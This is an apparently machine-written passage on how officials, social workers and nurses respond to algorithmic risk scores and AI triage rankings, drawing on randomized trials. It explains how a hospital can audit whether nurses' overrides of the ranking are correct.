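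From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, officials saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that it had little overall effect on their decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) then compared 1,891 decisions with the PSA's recommendations. Decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when officials could see it and in 69.9% when they couldn't. Seeing the PSA therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), and nearly all of the agreement would have existed without it.

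Agreement corrected for chance rises from 0.305 to 0.429, which gives an influence index of about 0.12, close to the figure for the endoscopy videos. The hospital can calculate the index the same way from a random display, without asking nurses for a first answer.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show a clearer effect on people with high scores. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, officials let 45% go home without paying when they saw the PSA and 58% when they didn't. This did not detectably change the number of new crimes or missed court dates. Danser and colleagues' best guess is that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County, and that bail deterred only about 5% of people from misbehaving.

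The trial is useful here because it measures the effect of showing reviewers a rule-based score. Experienced officials shifted their judgments modestly toward the score, although they saw no AI ranking beside it.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found almost the reverse in a child protection agency, where the score changed outcomes but people didn't follow it closely. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random set of the 4,681 cases in the trial, they could consult an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a child would end up in foster care. Teams with access to the score did not investigate more families overall, or fewer, and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Yet 21% fewer children in the group with the score later went to hospital with injuries.

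One explanation, suggested by the teams' notes, is that the workers spent more of the discussion on recent changes because the score already summarised the family's history. An auditor who measured only movement toward the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect. An AI ranking could likewise help or harm patients by changing what nurses look at, even if their final order is no closer to the AI's.

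A trial that hides the ranking in half of cases may also understate the effect of showing it in all of them. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who sees a score only occasionally may ignore it to stay consistent, but come to rely on it if it is always shown. A hospital could test this by showing some nurses the ranking on a quarter of their shifts and others on three quarters. If the second group follows the ranking more closely when they see it, showing it in every case would probably have a larger effect than the trial measured.

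### Why the effects in offices look smaller

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk assessment tools in the courts and conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. In the laboratory, by contrast, people choosing between similar job candidates followed a strongly biased AI about 90% of the time.

The most plausible reason is that people in offices know more about each case. Admissions officers read essays and recommendation letters, bail officials may have a police affidavit and a defense lawyer's account, and hotline workers hear the caller. People in experiments often have only a few lines of text, and they defer most when they have little evidence of their own. The university also presented its score as a rough guide to where officers should look, not as a recommendation.

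Some of the difference probably comes from how researchers measure the effect. The job candidates were almost equally qualified, so even a slight influence could change the choice, whereas most applicants to a selective university are far from the admission cutoff. If only one applicant in ten were close enough for the score to matter, an average effect of 0.42 points across all applicants would mean an effect of 4.2 points for those near the cutoff. The two admissions scores were also both reasonable, while many laboratory studies compare a right answer with a badly wrong one. People at work can also choose not to open a tool, though the child protection teams consulted theirs in at least 73% of decisions.

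These reasons only partly apply to triage. A nurse can see the patient, but has only a minute to decide and no file of essays to read. A triage queue also has no cutoff that most patients are far from, so even a slight change in a nurse's opinion can change a patient's place. Nurses may therefore not be as hard to sway as the admissions officers were.

### Checking whether overrides were right

Many hospitals could use their existing logs to count overrides, the cases in which a nurse decides differently from the AI. But the count is a poor measure of how well nurses review. Suppose an AI correctly sorts 90 of 100 patients into urgent and not urgent, and four nurses review its answers.

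| Nurse | Overrides | AI errors corrected | New errors | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides only the AI's errors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 10 | 1 | 9 | 82 |
| Overrides often, with some skill | 30 | 8 | 22 | 76 |

The second and third nurses have the same override rate, but one is perfect and the other does harm. A low rate doesn't show whether nurses looked at the patients, and a high rate can look like independent judgment even when most of the changes are mistakes. A high rate can also be justified. Bail officials went against the PSA in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following it would have led to more errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence on when judges' overrides help.

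Hospitals can't easily tell which overrides were right, because the decision changes what happens next. If a nurse moves a woman up the list and she recovers after early treatment, the hospital can't tell whether she would have been fine in the waiting room. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly choosing when to show the ranking avoids part of this problem. Suppose a hospital shows the ranking for 1,000 patients and hides it for another 1,000, chosen at random.

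| What happened | Ranking shown | Ranking hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Waited and got worse | 30 | 40 |
| Waited and stayed well | 800 | 780 |
| Seen immediately | 170 | 180 |

With the ranking, 10 fewer patients got worse while waiting. Nobody knows how many of those seen immediately could safely have waited. But because patients were randomly assigned, both groups should contain about the same number who would stay well if they waited. With the ranking, nurses let 20 more of these patients wait, so they must have sent about 20 fewer to immediate care unnecessarily. The hospital has learned how much the ranking reduced both kinds of error without knowing the total number of false alarms. The method works only if the ranking affects patients solely through the nurse's decision, so the doctor who treats them shouldn't see it.

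This shows the hospital whether the ranking improves decisions on average, but not whether a particular override was right. To check individual overrides, the hospital can ask experienced clinicians to judge a random sample of charts without seeing the AI's rank or the nurse's. The sample should include patients whose AI rank the nurse accepted, because otherwise the clinicians will miss the AI errors that the nurse did not catch.

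A chart may not mention blue lips, so a reviewing clinician could mark a good override as a mistake. Nurses should therefore record a short reason for large changes. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) used similar records from college advisors who worked alongside an algorithm. They tested whether the advisors' actions were related to students' later results among students who looked the same in the data an algorithm could use. Five kinds of action were related to later results, and the advisors' notes mentioned facts missing from that data, such as money trouble. But Schechtman and colleagues also prove that observational records alone can't establish that the actions reflected expertise.

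A review of past overrides comes too late to help or harm the patients in the sample, but it could harm later patients. If managers use the results to blame nurses for wrong overrides but never for wrongly accepting the AI's rank, nurses will learn to accept it.

The hospital should repeat the audit whenever the vendor retrains the model, and from time to time even if nothing has changed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites Stevenson and Doleac's research on sentencing in Virginia, where risk scores influenced judges but the judges used them less over time. Nurses could also come to rely on the tool less, or more, and an audit from its first month wouldn't detect the change.
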